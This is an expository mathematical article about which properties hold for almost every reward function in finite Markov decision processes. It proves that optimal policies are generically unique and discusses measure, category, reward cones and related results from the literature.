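# What Holds for Almost All Reward Functions in Finite Markov Decision Processes

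## Finite decision problems, reward spaces and the meanings of "almost all"

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The model comes from operations research and is now the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act. An MDP is finite when it has finitely many states and actions.

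Many natural claims about finite MDPs are true for nearly every reward function but false for a few. For example, the claim that there is exactly one best policy fails when the reward is zero everywhere, because all policies are then equally good. Mathematicians deal with such exceptions by proving the claim for "almost all" reward functions. Such theorems address whether the best policy is unique, how it changes as the agent grows more patient, and how much of a reward function an observer can recover from behaviour. But "almost all" has two technical meanings that can contradict each other, and both are defined only relative to a specified set of reward functions.

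### The model and its values

In the notation of *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026), a finite MDP has n states, and each state s has a finite, non-empty set of actions A(s). For each state s and action a in A(s), there is a row P(· | s, a) of n transition probabilities that add up to 1. The MDP also has a reward r and a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent.

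An example small enough to work by hand has three states: Start, Later and End. In Start the agent can stop, which gives an immediate reward of x and leads to End, or wait, which gives no reward and leads to Later. The only action in Later gives a reward of y and leads to End, where the reward is 0 forever. Stopping therefore has value x, and waiting has value γy.

A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, so a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. The example has two, "stop" and "wait".

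Fix a deterministic policy π. Let P^π be the n-by-n matrix whose row for state s is P(· | s, π(s)), and let r^π be the column of rewards that π collects. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of all rewards when the agent starts in s and follows π. It equals the first reward plus γ times the expected value of wherever the agent lands, so V^π = r^π + γP^π V^π, and hence

V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r^π,

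where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists. Suppose some vector u satisfied (I − γP^π)u = 0, which is to say u = γP^π u. Each entry of P^π u is a weighted average of the entries of u, so the largest entry of u in absolute value would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, u must be zero, and a square matrix that sends only the zero vector to zero is invertible.

The inverse equals the infinite sum I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, where the entries of (P^π)^t are the probabilities of being in each state after t steps. Row s of the inverse therefore lists the discounted expected number of visits that π makes to each state, starting from s. This list is the policy's occupancy. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls it the "visit distribution". Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example with γ = 0.9. Starting from Start,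 the occupancy of "wait" is 1 for Start, 0.9 for Later and 8.1 for End, while that of "stop" is 1, 0 and 9.

The formula's most important property is that it is linear in the reward. For a fixed policy, transitions and γ, the value is a weighted sum of rewards with weights that do not depend on the reward, so doubling every reward doubles the value, and adding two reward functions adds their values. The same formula holds for randomised policies, with transition rows and rewards averaged over actions according to the policy's probabilities.

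The optimal value of a state is the largest value that any policy achieves there. It is the only solution of

V(s) = max over a in A(s) of { r(s, a) + γ P(· | s, a) · V },

and an action is optimal in s when it attains this maximum. A deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it picks an optimal action in every state. Such a policy exists for every reward function, with no exceptions; only its uniqueness can fail. Because the optimal value is the largest of finitely many linear functions of the reward, it is itself piecewise linear, as Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, notes. In the example at γ = 0.9 it is the larger of x and 0.9y. Its graph over the plane of pairs (x, y) consists of two flat sheets that meet in a crease along the line x = 0.9y.

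That crease is a line of ties. A tie is a reward and a state at which two or more actions are both optimal. To locate ties in general it helps to have the advantage of an action, the gain from taking it once and then following π, compared with following π at once:

A^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ P(· | s, a) · V^π − V^π(s).

A policy is optimal exactly when none of its advantages is positive, and another action ties with the policy's own choice when that action's advantage is zero. For a fixed policy, the advantage is linear in the reward, as value is. A tie therefore occurs only when the reward satisfies one of finitely many linear equations, one for each policy, state and alternative action. In the example, the advantage of stopping over the policy "wait" is x − 0.9y.

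### Three spaces of rewards

A reward function on a finite MDP is a finite list of numbers, so it is a point in a Euclidean space. The dimension of that space depends on the reward's arguments. A state reward r(s) has one number for each of the n states, a state–action reward r(s, a) has one for each of the m available state–action pairs, and a transition reward r(s, a, s′), which may also depend on the next state, has mn. For the stop-or-wait problem, the three dimensions are 3, 4 and 12.

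Turner and colleagues define rewards on states. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines them on transitions, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) allows any of the three forms but excludes rewards that depend on the agent's history. The choice can determine whether a claim about almost all rewards is true, though for many other purposes it is a matter of taste.

A state reward is a state–action reward that ignores the action. If any state has more than one action, m exceeds n, and the state rewards form a lower-dimensional subspace of the state–action rewards, which has zero volume in that space. A theorem about almost every r(s, a) may therefore fail for every r(s). For example, two actions in the same state with identical transition probabilities are equally good under every state reward, but under a state–action reward they are equally good only if they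 have the same reward.

The stop-or-wait problem shows a milder version of the effect. Let every action carry its own reward: x for stopping, w for waiting, y for the action in Later and z for each step in End. Stopping is then worth x + γz/(1 − γ), and waiting is worth w + γy + γ²z/(1 − γ). The two are equal when

x − w = γ(y − z).

Setting w = z = 0 recovers the line x = γy. If rewards may depend only on the state, however, stopping and waiting must give the same reward in Start, so x = w and the condition becomes y = z. Whether the agent should wait then no longer depends on the discount factor.

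Moving from r(s, a) to r(s, a, s′) causes less trouble. A transition reward affects the choice of action only through its average over next states, r̄(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) r(s, a, s′), where the sum runs over s′. Substituting this average turns a linear equation in r̄ into a linear equation in r, where the coefficient of r(s, a, s′) is the coefficient of r̄(s, a) times P(s′ | s, a). For each (s, a), at least one of these probabilities is positive, so an equation with a non-zero coefficient still has one after the substitution. Therefore, if a result holds for all state–action rewards except those satisfying one of finitely many such equations, it also holds for all transition rewards except those satisfying one of finitely many.

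The averaging does depend on the transition probabilities, and the reward domains differ again in how much they reveal about these. Batra asks how much an observer learns about unknown transition probabilities from the optimal actions for every reward in a given class. Transition rewards determine the probabilities at every state with at least two actions. With state–action rewards, a continuous family of different dynamics remains possible, and it has dimension n(n − 1) near any dynamics whose probabilities are all positive. State rewards reveal even less. In one of Batra's examples, with two states and two actions, two different sets of transition probabilities give the same optimal actions for every state reward, and those actions depend only on which state has the higher reward.

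"Almost all" can also apply to things other than rewards. Batra proves that almost every strictly positive set of transition probabilities is identifiable from transition rewards, provided that there are at least two states and at least one has more than one action. One of Turner's results, about the ordering of visit distributions, holds for almost every reward at all but finitely many discount factors.

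### Two kinds of smallness

In the measure sense, a set of reward functions is negligible when it is a null set, meaning that it has zero volume (Lebesgue measure). Equivalently, for every ε > 0, the set can be covered by countably many boxes of total volume below ε. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, in *Prevalence*, list the properties that make this a sensible notion of "negligible": a null set contains no open ball, its subsets and translates are null, and the union of countably many null sets is null. An absolutely continuous distribution, which is one that has a density, gives every null set probability zero, so a property of almost every reward function holds with probability 1 for a reward function drawn from any such distribution. The property may not hold with probability 1 under a distribution without a density, such as one that puts all its weight on a single reward function.

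The other notion of "almost all" comes from topology and does not depend on volume. A set is nowhere dense when its closure (the set together with all its limit points) contains no open ball. Equivalently, every ball contains a smaller ball disjoint from the set. A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a residual set is the complement of a meagre one. Topologists usually call a property "generic" when it holds on a residual set. By Baire's category theorem, every residual set in a complete metric space, such as Euclidean space, is dense, so there are generic cases arbitrarily close to any point.

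Density is a much weaker condition than any of these. A set is dense when every open ball contains at least one of its points. The rational and irrational numbers are both dense in the real line, but the rationals are a countable union of single points, each of which has length zero and is nowhere dense, so they are null and meagre. A property that holds for a dense set of rewards may therefore still fail for almost every reward, in both the measure and the category sense.

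A set can also be large topologically but small in volume, or the reverse. One of the constructions in *Prevalence* is easiest to see in binary digits. It uses the numbers between 0 and 1 that have, for some n above 10, only zeros in places n + 1 to 2n and a 1 somewhere later. For a given n, these numbers make up a fraction 2^(−n) of the interval, so altogether they fill less than a thousandth of it. They still form a dense open set, because any finite string of digits can continue with a long enough run of zeros. The remaining numbers form a nowhere dense set that has more than 99.9% of the length.

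The Liouville numbers, which fractions approximate extraordinarily well, are a starker example. A real number is Liouville if, for any positive c and n, some fraction p/q lies within c/q^n of it. These numbers form a residual set of measure zero. The remaining real numbers, called Diophantine, form a meagre set that has full measure in every interval.

| Set | Null | Nowhere dense | Meagre | Dense |
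|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the plane | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rational numbers | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The leftover set in the binary-digit construction | no | yes | yes | no |
| Liouville numbers | yes | no | no | yes |
| Diophantine numbers | no | no | yes | yes |

An unexplained "generic" is therefore ambiguous, and a proof in one sense does not carry over to the other for free.

The measure sense of "almost all" works only because the MDP is finite. An infinite-dimensional space has no analogue of volume, as Hunt and colleagues explain. Suppose that a measure is unchanged by translation and that some ball of radius ε has finite measure. In infinitely many dimensions, that ball contains infinitely many disjoint balls of radius ε/4. These all have the same measure, which must be zero because their total is finite. In a separable space (one with a countable dense subset), countably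 many of the small balls cover everything, so the whole space has measure zero. With a continuum of states, reward functions form a space of this kind, and "almost every" needs a different definition. Hunt and colleagues propose one that agrees with the zero-volume definition in finite dimensions.

### Finitely many hyperplanes

The two notions agree for the sets that come up most often with finite MDPs. A hyperplane in d-dimensional space is the set of points r that satisfy one linear equation c · r = b, where c is a nonzero vector. It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

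**Lemma.** A finite union of hyperplanes is closed, nowhere dense and null.

*Proof.* Each hyperplane is closed because c · r is continuous in r, so any limit of points satisfying the hyperplane's equation also satisfies it. A finite union of closed sets is closed.

No hyperplane contains a ball. If c · r = b, then moving from r to r + εc changes the left side by ε|c|², which is not zero, so points arbitrarily close to r lie off the hyperplane. Any open ball therefore contains a point off the first hyperplane and, since the hyperplane is closed, a smaller open ball around that point that misses it. By the same argument, this smaller ball contains another that also misses the second hyperplane. After finitely many steps, we have a ball that misses every hyperplane, so their union is nowhere dense.

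For volume, choose a coordinate whose coefficient in c is not zero. Once the other coordinates are fixed, the equation determines this one. Every line parallel to that axis therefore meets the hyperplane in exactly one point, which has length zero, and integrating over the other coordinates (Fubini's theorem) gives volume zero. A finite union of null sets is null. ∎

The complement of such a union is open, dense and of full measure. If the exceptions to a theorem all lie in finitely many hyperplanes, "almost every" is correct in both senses. Because the complement is open, a reward outside these hyperplanes also stays outside them under any small enough change, which neither sense guarantees alone.

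Turner and colleagues prove zero volume differently. For two distinct vectors, the rewards that give both the same dot product form a hyperplane, which is convex and has no interior. Convex sets without interior have zero Lebesgue measure. By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, any absolutely continuous distribution has a density, so it gives the hyperplane probability zero. The argument needs convexity, since the leftover set in the binary-digit construction also has no interior but fills nearly the whole interval. The usual proof that convex sets without interior are null places the set inside a hyperplane and relies on hyperplanes being null, so the coordinate calculation is more elementary. The convexity argument also has to treat one hyperplane at a time, because a union of hyperplanes may not be convex, as with two crossing lines.

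The lemma requires c to be nonzero. If every coefficient in c is zero and b = 0, the equation becomes 0 = 0 and holds for every reward, as it does for the two identical buttons under state rewards. Most of the work in applying the lemma is checking that some coefficient is nonzero in the chosen reward space.

Reward functions in a set of zero volume can still be common in practice. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent's estimates of the long-run worth of each action can be used to work out the transitions of its environment. In a deterministic finite MDP, a single generic reward function is enough. But the paper's opening example is a maze with a very common kind of reward, where one goal square gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. The optimal value of a square in this maze depends only on its distance from the goal, so the agent's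 estimates cannot be used to tell apart two squares that are equally far away.

In the stop-or-wait problem with γ = 0.9 and all payments other than x and y set to zero, the lemma applies to a single line, x = 0.9y. At x = 8 and y = 10, waiting is worth 9 and is strictly better. The point (8, 10) lies about 0.74 from the line, so moving it by less than that cannot change the choice. At x = 9 and y = 10, the agent is indifferent, and any change to x alone makes one option strictly better.

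The discount factor has to be fixed first. For each γ, the ties form the line x = γy, which is null, so almost every reward is free of ties at that γ. But any reward with 0 < x < y is a tie at γ = x/y, so the lines for all γ between 0 and 1 together contain a wedge of infinite area. The lemma does not cover this union, because it consists of uncountably many lines, and it is false that almost every reward is free of ties at all discount factors. For a fixed reward, at most one discount factor produces a tie, unless x and y are both zero.

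## Why almost every reward has exactly one optimal policy

The agent in the stop-or-wait problem is indifferent only when its reward lies on one hyperplane. Similarly, in every finite MDP with a fixed discount factor, ties occur only on finitely many hyperplanes, and a reward that lies on none of them has exactly one optimal policy.

### Having a deterministic optimal policy and having only one

The phrase "optimal policies are deterministic" can mean two things. One is that every reward function has at least one deterministic optimal policy, which is always true. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* calls such a policy "uniformly optimal" because it does as well as possible from every starting state.

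The phrase can also mean that only deterministic policies are optimal, which is false whenever actions tie. In the stop-or-wait problem with γ = 0.9, x = 9 and y = 10, both choices are worth 9, so an agent that tosses a coin also gets 9. Mixing tied actions in any proportions gives another optimal policy, so a reward has either one optimal policy or infinitely many. If it has only one, that policy must be deterministic, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Training objectives with a bonus for randomness are different, since their only optimum can be a randomised policy. As *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, all optimal policies have the same value function, so the choice among them doesn't affect the agent's expected return.

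Uniqueness requires "optimal" to mean optimal from every state. If only the value from one starting state counts, the agent's choices in states it never reaches don't affect that value. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that two policies with the same occupancy must agree wherever that occupancy is positive and can differ arbitrarily elsewhere. If Later offered two actions instead of one, an agent that began in Start and did best to stop would never reach Later, so two policies that both stop and differ only in Later would both be optimal from Start. This would happen for every reward that makes stopping strictly better, and these rewards form an open set with positive volume.

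### The proof for state–action rewards

**Theorem.** Fix the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. The state–action rewards with more than one optimal policy lie in a finite union of hyperplanes.

*Proof.* Take a deterministic policy π, a state s and an action a that π does not take in s. The advantage of a is

A^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ P(· | s, a) · V^π − V^π(s).

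The values V^π depend only on the rewards r(t, π(t)) that π collects in each state t. Since a is not π(s), r(s, a) is not one of these rewards, so it appears only once in the formula for the advantage, with coefficient 1. The advantage is linear in r and has a nonzero coefficient, so the reward functions for which it equals zero form a hyperplane, H(π, s, a).

Now suppose that a reward has two different optimal policies. They differ in some state s, so between them they use at least two actions there. Every action that an optimal policy uses is an optimal action. Let a and b be two of these actions, and let π be a deterministic policy that picks b in s and some optimal action in every other state. This π is optimal, so V^π is the optimal value. Because a is optimal as well, taking a once and then following π loses nothing, which means that A^π(s, a) = 0. The reward lies on H(π, s, a), and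 there are only finitely many choices of π, s and a. ∎

The lemma on hyperplanes therefore implies that almost every state–action reward, in the sense of both measure and category, has exactly one optimal policy. Averaging over next states extends the result to transition rewards r(s, a, s′).

The proof relies on being able to change r(s, a) while holding every other reward fixed. A family of rewards with fewer free parameters may lie entirely inside one of the hyperplanes, in which case every member can have a tie.

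Each of the N deterministic policies uses n of the m state–action pairs, and the proof involves one hyperplane for each pair a policy leaves unused, or N(m − n) in total. These hyperplanes coincide in pairs, because if A^π(s, a) = 0, then switching π to a in state s gives a policy with the same values, under which the old action also has advantage zero. There are therefore at most N(m − n)/2 different hyperplanes. The stop-or-wait problem has two policies, four state–action pairs and three states, which gives the single hyperplane x − w = γ(y − z). An MDP with ten states and four actions per state has 1,048,576 deterministic policies and up to about 15.7 million hyperplanes. Their union still has zero volume, though a typical reward may be close to one of them.

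If the reward is known only approximately, it matters how close the unused actions are to being optimal. Suppose π is optimal and every action it doesn't use has an advantage of −δ or lower, for some δ > 0. Changing each reward by at most ε changes the values V^π by at most ε/(1 − γ) and the advantages by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). So π remains the only optimal policy as long as ε < δ(1 − γ)/2. For δ = 1, this bound on ε is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

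In *Robust optimal strategies in Markov decision problems*, Oren and Solan (2014) proved the more general result that an optimal strategy in a finite MDP is robust if and only if it is the only optimal one. They call an optimal strategy robust if it is also optimal in every decision problem close enough to the original, including problems that change over time.

### The cones of rewards

A deterministic policy π is optimal when none of its advantages is positive. This gives m − n linear inequalities in the reward, one for each unused action. Positive multiples and sums of rewards that satisfy these inequalities also satisfy them, so the rewards for which π is optimal form a polyhedral cone, a flat-sided region that extends from the origin without end. Because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, the N cones together cover the whole reward space. They overlap only at rewards for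 which two actions in some state tie for optimal.

An example with two states makes this visible. An agent in Left or Right can either stay where it is or move to the other state. Staying in Left pays a and moving from Left pays b, while staying in Right pays c and moving from Right pays d. The reward space has four dimensions, but the optimal policy depends on only two combinations of the rewards, the advantages of moving over the policy that always stays:

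p = b + γc/(1 − γ) − a/(1 − γ) for moving from Left,

q = d + γa/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) for moving from Right.

Each of the four deterministic policies then has its own sector of the (p, q) plane.

| Policy | Uniquely optimal when |
|---|---|
| Stay in both states | p < 0 and q < 0 |
| Move from Left, stay in Right | p > 0 and q < −γp |
| Stay in Left, move from Right | q > 0 and p < −γq |
| Move from both states | p + γq > 0 and q + γp > 0 |

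The ties lie on the four half-lines that separate the sectors. The corresponding hyperplanes from the proof are the full lines, so they also contain rewards without ties. For instance, at p = 0 and q = 1, always staying has the same value as moving only from Left, but moving from both states is better than either and is the only optimal policy. The theorem requires only that every tie lies on one of the hyperplanes. The sectors also differ in width, and the theorem does not determine which policy is most often optimal.

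Each cone has an explicit description in any finite MDP. A reward makes π optimal exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ P(· | s, a) · v − g(s, a),

where v is any list of n numbers, g(s, a) is never negative, and g(s, a) = 0 whenever a = π(s). The numbers v turn out to be the optimal values, and g(s, a) is what the agent loses by taking a once before returning to π. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a formula of this kind for problems with a fixed number of steps, and credits Metelli and colleagues (2021) with the explicit version for problems without an end. The subject of that paper, inverse reinforcement learning, is the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, and the cone is the set of answers compatible with an observed optimal policy.

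The formula has n free numbers in v and m − n non-negative numbers in g. If all the numbers in g are positive, π is the only optimal policy, and these rewards make up the open interior of π's cone. If exactly one is zero, the reward lies on a wall between π's cone and the cone of the policy that takes the corresponding action in place of π's own choice. Each cone therefore has m − n walls, each separating it from the cone of a policy that differs in a single state.

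Each of the N cones has a nonempty interior, and every deterministic policy is the unique optimum for some open set of state–action rewards. Batra shows how to move from any reward in the cone of π to one at which π is uniquely optimal. Adding ε > 0 to the reward for each action that π takes raises V^π by ε/(1 − γ) in every state and lowers the advantage of each unused action by exactly ε, so an advantage that was zero or negative becomes strictly negative. For example, starting from the zero reward with ε = 1 gives a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for every other action, which makes π uniquely optimal.

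It also helps to look at the same geometry from the side of the policies. Choose the starting state at random, with a positive probability for each state. The occupancies of all policies, counted over state–action pairs, then form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, with one corner for each deterministic policy. A policy's expected value is the dot product of its occupancy and the reward, so the best occupancy is the one that lies farthest in the direction of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses this picture to describe the rewards for which a demonstrator with occupancy d_e is optimal. They are the rewards r with

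r · (d_e − d) ≥ 0 for every achievable occupancy d,

which geometers call the normal cone of the polytope at d_e. (The paper also requires the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which fixes their scale.) At a corner, the normal cone has an interior. A policy that really does randomise in some state lies on an edge or a larger face, and the normal cone there is flat. Any given randomised policy is therefore optimal only for a null set of rewards.

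### Rewards that make every action optimal

If g is zero everywhere in the formula for the cones, the reward becomes

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ P(· | s, a) · v.

If r(s, a) = v(s) − γ P(· | s, a) · v for every state s and action a, then r(s, a) + γ P(· | s, a) · v equals v(s) for every action in every state. So v satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and every action attains the maximum, which makes every policy optimal. Conversely, if every action is optimal and the optimal value is v, then r(s, a) + γ P(· | s, a) · v = v(s) for every state and action, and rearranging gives the same formula for r. Batra proves both directions.

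Such rewards form a linear subspace. Its dimension is n, because different choices of v have different optimal values and hence give different rewards. The subspace contains the zero reward, from v = 0, and every constant reward, since setting v equal to c in all states gives a reward of c(1 − γ) everywhere. A less obvious member comes from the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and v equal to 10 in Left and 20 in Right. The rewards are then 1 for staying in Left, −8 for moving from Left, 2 for staying in Right, and 11 for moving from Right. In each state, the difference between the two immediate rewards cancels the difference in discounted future reward, so all four policies are equally good.

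Adding one of these rewards to any other reward raises the value of every policy by v and leaves all advantages unchanged, so the reward stays in the same cone. This is why the four-dimensional reward space of the two-state example could be drawn as a plane. The all-actions-optimal rewards form a two-dimensional subspace, which appears in the plane as the point p = q = 0, where the four sectors meet. In general, the subspace is null whenever some state has a choice of actions, since n is then smaller than m. In the stop-or-wait problem, it has dimension 3 out of 4, so it is the whole hyperplane of ties. The agent there has a choice in only one state, between two actions, so any tie is between all policies.

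### Rewards that depend only on the state

The proof breaks down for state rewards r(s), because changing the reward for one action in a state changes it for all the others too. The immediate reward cancels out of the comparison, and the advantage of a over π(s) becomes

A^π(s, a) = γ [P(· | s, a) − P(· | s, π(s))] · (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r.

Since the matrix is invertible, the coefficients of r are all zero only if the bracket is zero. If the two actions have the same transition probabilities, they are equally good for every state reward. Otherwise, the advantage vanishes only on a hyperplane, as before.

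One of Batra's examples is an MDP with two states. The first state has two actions, each leading to either state with probability one half, and the second has a single action. No state reward has a unique optimal policy in this MDP, although almost every state–action reward does. So the general result for state rewards is only that, outside finitely many hyperplanes, all optimal actions in a state have the same transition probabilities. Turner calls such actions equivalent. Swapping one for another does not change the visit distribution, which can therefore be unique even when the optimal policy is not.

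Turner's thesis states that, at any fixed γ and for any starting state, almost every state reward has exactly one optimal visit distribution. The proof begins by reconstructing a state reward from its optimal value function V. If a policy π is greedy with respect to V, the reward is (I − γP^π)V, so two different state rewards never have the same optimal values. (Two state–action rewards can, because lowering the reward of an already suboptimal action doesn't change the optimal values.) Therefore, a policy's visit distributions from different starting states are linearly independent. If two actions have different transition probabilities, they lead to different mixtures of these visit distributions, so they tie only when the reward lies on a particular hyperplane. The policy used in this step varies with the reward, but there are finitely many policies and so finitely many hyperplanes.

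Turner and colleagues give a shorter argument. Deterministic policies produce finitely many visit distributions from each state, and any two distinct distributions give equal value only for rewards on a hyperplane, so almost every reward has exactly one optimal policy.

State rewards also leave some policies without an open region of their own. In the two-state example, suppose the agent receives reward x in Left and y in Right, whatever it does. Then p = γ(y − x)/(1 − γ) and q = −p, so the state rewards lie on a diagonal line in the plane of sectors. The line crosses the sectors of the two policies that go to one state and stay there. It touches the other two sectors only at the origin, where x = y and all policies tie. Moving back and forth forever is therefore never uniquely optimal under a state reward, since settling in the better state beats it unless x = y. Turner and colleagues call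 the visit distribution of such a policy dominated. Turner adds that whenever a dominated visit distribution is optimal, at least two non-dominated ones are optimal as well. Under state–action rewards, rewarding the agent only for moving between the states makes moving back and forth uniquely optimal.

### When there are infinitely many actions

The list of hyperplanes is finite only because the set of actions is finite. Suppose instead that in a single state the agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives reward r(a), where r is continuous. The optimal policy is unique when r has exactly one highest point, as −(a − ½)² does. For any small ε > 0, if we lower this reward to −ε² wherever it is higher than that, it changes by at most ε² anywhere, yet every action within ε of ½ becomes optimal. An arbitrarily small change to the reward can therefore destroy uniqueness, so the set of reward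 functions with a unique optimal policy is not open.

The optimum is still unique for a residual set of continuous cost functions. For each positive whole number k, the costs whose lowest points all fit inside some interval shorter than 1/k form an open dense set. A cost that belongs to all of these sets has only one lowest point, so the set of costs with a unique optimum contains a countable intersection of open dense sets. Proving a similar claim about measure would take more work, because the space of continuous cost functions is infinite-dimensional.

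Leizarowitz and Zaslavski (2007), in *Uniqueness and Stability of Optimal Policies of Finite State Markov Decision Processes*, proved a theorem of this type for MDPs with finitely many states and compact action sets, such as closed intervals. They consider "unicost" MDPs, in which, roughly, the lowest achievable long-run average cost is the same from every starting state. Under a suitable distance between such MDPs, the set of MDPs with "essentially unique and stable" cost-minimising actions contains a countable intersection of open dense sets, so the property is generic in the sense of category.

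Leizarowitz and Zaslavski let the whole MDP vary, and a residual set of MDPs can exclude every reward for a particular environment. For example, two actions in a finite MDP rarely have exactly the same transition probabilities when all the probabilities can vary, but in an environment where they do, no state reward breaks the tie. The hyperplane theorem avoids this problem because it holds for each fixed set of transition probabilities.

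Ortega-Gutiérrez, Montes-de-Oca and Lemus-Rodríguez (2016), in *Uniqueness of Optimal Policies as a Generic Property*, allow infinitely many states as well as infinitely many actions, under continuity conditions that all finite MDPs with non-negative costs satisfy. They start with a discounted MDP and one of its optimal policies, f\*. They then add a penalty to the cost of each action a in state x:

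c\*(x, a) = c(x, a) + ε φ(a, f\*(x)),

where φ measures the distance between actions. Following f\* costs the same as before, since its actions are at distance zero from themselves. Any other action costs strictly more than before, so a policy that departs from f\* anywhere is no longer optimal there. In a finite MDP where different actions are at distance 1, the penalty is Batra's bonus for following the policy, apart from a constant that affects all actions equally.

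The main theorem is that near any MDP there is another with a unique optimal policy. The title uses the word "generic", but this is a density result, which is weak on its own because a dense set can be meagre and have measure zero. The construction gives more than density because, for every positive ε, it leaves the transition probabilities and optimal values unchanged and can make any chosen optimal policy the unique one. However, if the distances between actions are unbounded, the penalty for some actions is large even when ε is small.

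In their final remarks, Ortega-Gutiérrez and colleagues describe the theorem as "a specific density property" and leave open whether the MDPs with unique optimal policies form a generic set under some natural topology. (They write that the set might be "of first category", which means meagre, so they presumably mean that its complement is.) The hyperplane theorem settles the question for finite MDPs with fixed transition probabilities, because it shows that the set of rewards with a unique optimal policy is open, dense and of full measure. For infinitely many actions, the example with the flattened cost shows that the set is not open if distance means the largest change in cost.

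### A fixed reward in a random environment

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, exchange the roles of reward and environment by fixing a non-constant state reward and letting the transition probabilities vary. They ask how much an observer who knows nothing about the environment learns about it from seeing an optimal policy, which they take as a measure of how much an AI agent must implicitly represent about its world.

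A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, not a linear function of them, so the hyperplane argument does not apply. The ratio arises because the entries of (I − γP^π)⁻¹ are polynomials divided by the determinant of I − γP^π, which is never zero. The value is therefore real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, and so is the difference between the values of two policies. A real-analytic function on a connected region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a null set. To show that two policies have different values for almost all transition probabilities, it is therefore enough to find one environment in which their values differ.

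Two different deterministic policies take different actions in at least one state. To construct an environment where they earn different rewards, let the first policy's action in that state lead to the highest-reward state with certainty, and let every other action, there and elsewhere, lead to a state chosen uniformly at random. The first policy then visits the highest-reward state more often and earns more. This argument requires a non-constant reward, since under a constant reward every policy earns the same in every environment. Because there are finitely many pairs of policies, all environments outside a null set have a unique optimal policy. The exceptional set is also nowhere dense, since the zeros of a continuous function form a closed set and a closed null set contains no ball.

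The number of bits comes from a symmetry. Suppose that each of the n states has k actions, which gives kⁿ deterministic policies. Take any two of them and, in each state where they differ, swap the transition probabilities of the two actions. The swap only relabels coordinates, so it preserves volume. It also turns the environments in which one policy is optimal into those in which the other is. Therefore every policy is optimal in the same share of environments, 1/kⁿ of the total volume. An observer who starts with a uniform distribution over environments and learns the optimal policy can rule out all but that share, which amounts to

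log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k bits

of information, or n log m in the paper's notation, where m is the number of actions per state. Uniqueness is essential to this calculation. If ties had positive volume, the environment would not determine the policy, and the information would depend on how the agent broke ties.

For ten states with four actions each, the optimal policy gives 20 bits of information about the environment. The transition probabilities have 360 free real-valued parameters, so the policy determines very little of the environment. The figure is the same for every non-constant state reward and every discount factor between 0 and 1. Harwood and colleagues also obtain it for long-run average reward, and for total reward over a fixed number of steps if there is more than one step or every starting state has positive probability.

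Writing the policy down also takes exactly twenty bits, two for each of the ten states. The paper proves that no prior distribution over environments can give a higher figure, because the policy has only kⁿ possible values, and that any prior unaffected by relabelling the actions gives exactly this figure. Other priors can give much less. If observers are already nearly certain that the first action is best in every state, they learn almost nothing from seeing the optimal policy. The paper calls its result a "precise information-theoretic lower bound" on the world model that optimality requires, but this depends on the symmetric prior. The symmetry also requires rewards that ignore the action, since a reward attached to an action stays with that action when the transition probabilities are swapped.

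## Where ties and randomised policies are not negligible

The theorem that almost every reward has exactly one optimal policy assumes that each r(s, a) can take any real value, whatever the other rewards are. It also assumes that the agent maximises only expected discounted reward, always knows which state it is in, and can follow any policy. Without these assumptions, the exceptions may no longer be negligible. In some cases many rewards have several optimal policies, and in others the best available policy has to randomise.

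### Rewards with few free parameters

People who write reward functions often reward one goal and set every other reward to zero, so only one number can vary. More generally, suppose the rewards are restricted to a linear subspace L of the full reward space. Each hyperplane in the uniqueness proof either contains L or meets it in a subspace of lower dimension, which has zero volume inside L. So if none of these hyperplanes contains L, almost every reward in L has exactly one optimal policy.

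Ties can occur for every reward function in a restricted family, as in this two-by-two grid. The agent starts in the top-left square, can move right or down, and stays where it is if it runs into a wall. The bottom-right square gives a reward of x at every step, and the agent never leaves it. All other rewards are zero. If x is positive, "right then down" and "down then right" both reach the corner after two steps and have value γ²x/(1 − γ). If x is negative, the agent can avoid the corner by moving right and then pushing against the wall forever, or by moving down and doing the same, and both plans have value 0. The first move is therefore a tie for every x, so the optimal policy is never unique. Some optimal policy is still deterministic, since the agent can pick one of the routes.

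The tie comes from a symmetry. Reflecting the grid in its diagonal swaps "right" and "down" but leaves the starting square and the reward unchanged, so the agent can earn as much by starting down as by starting right. Adding a reward of 0.01 in the top-right square breaks the symmetry and makes "right" the only optimal first move for every x. In a ten-by-ten grid with a positive reward only in the far corner, all 48,620 shortest routes tie.

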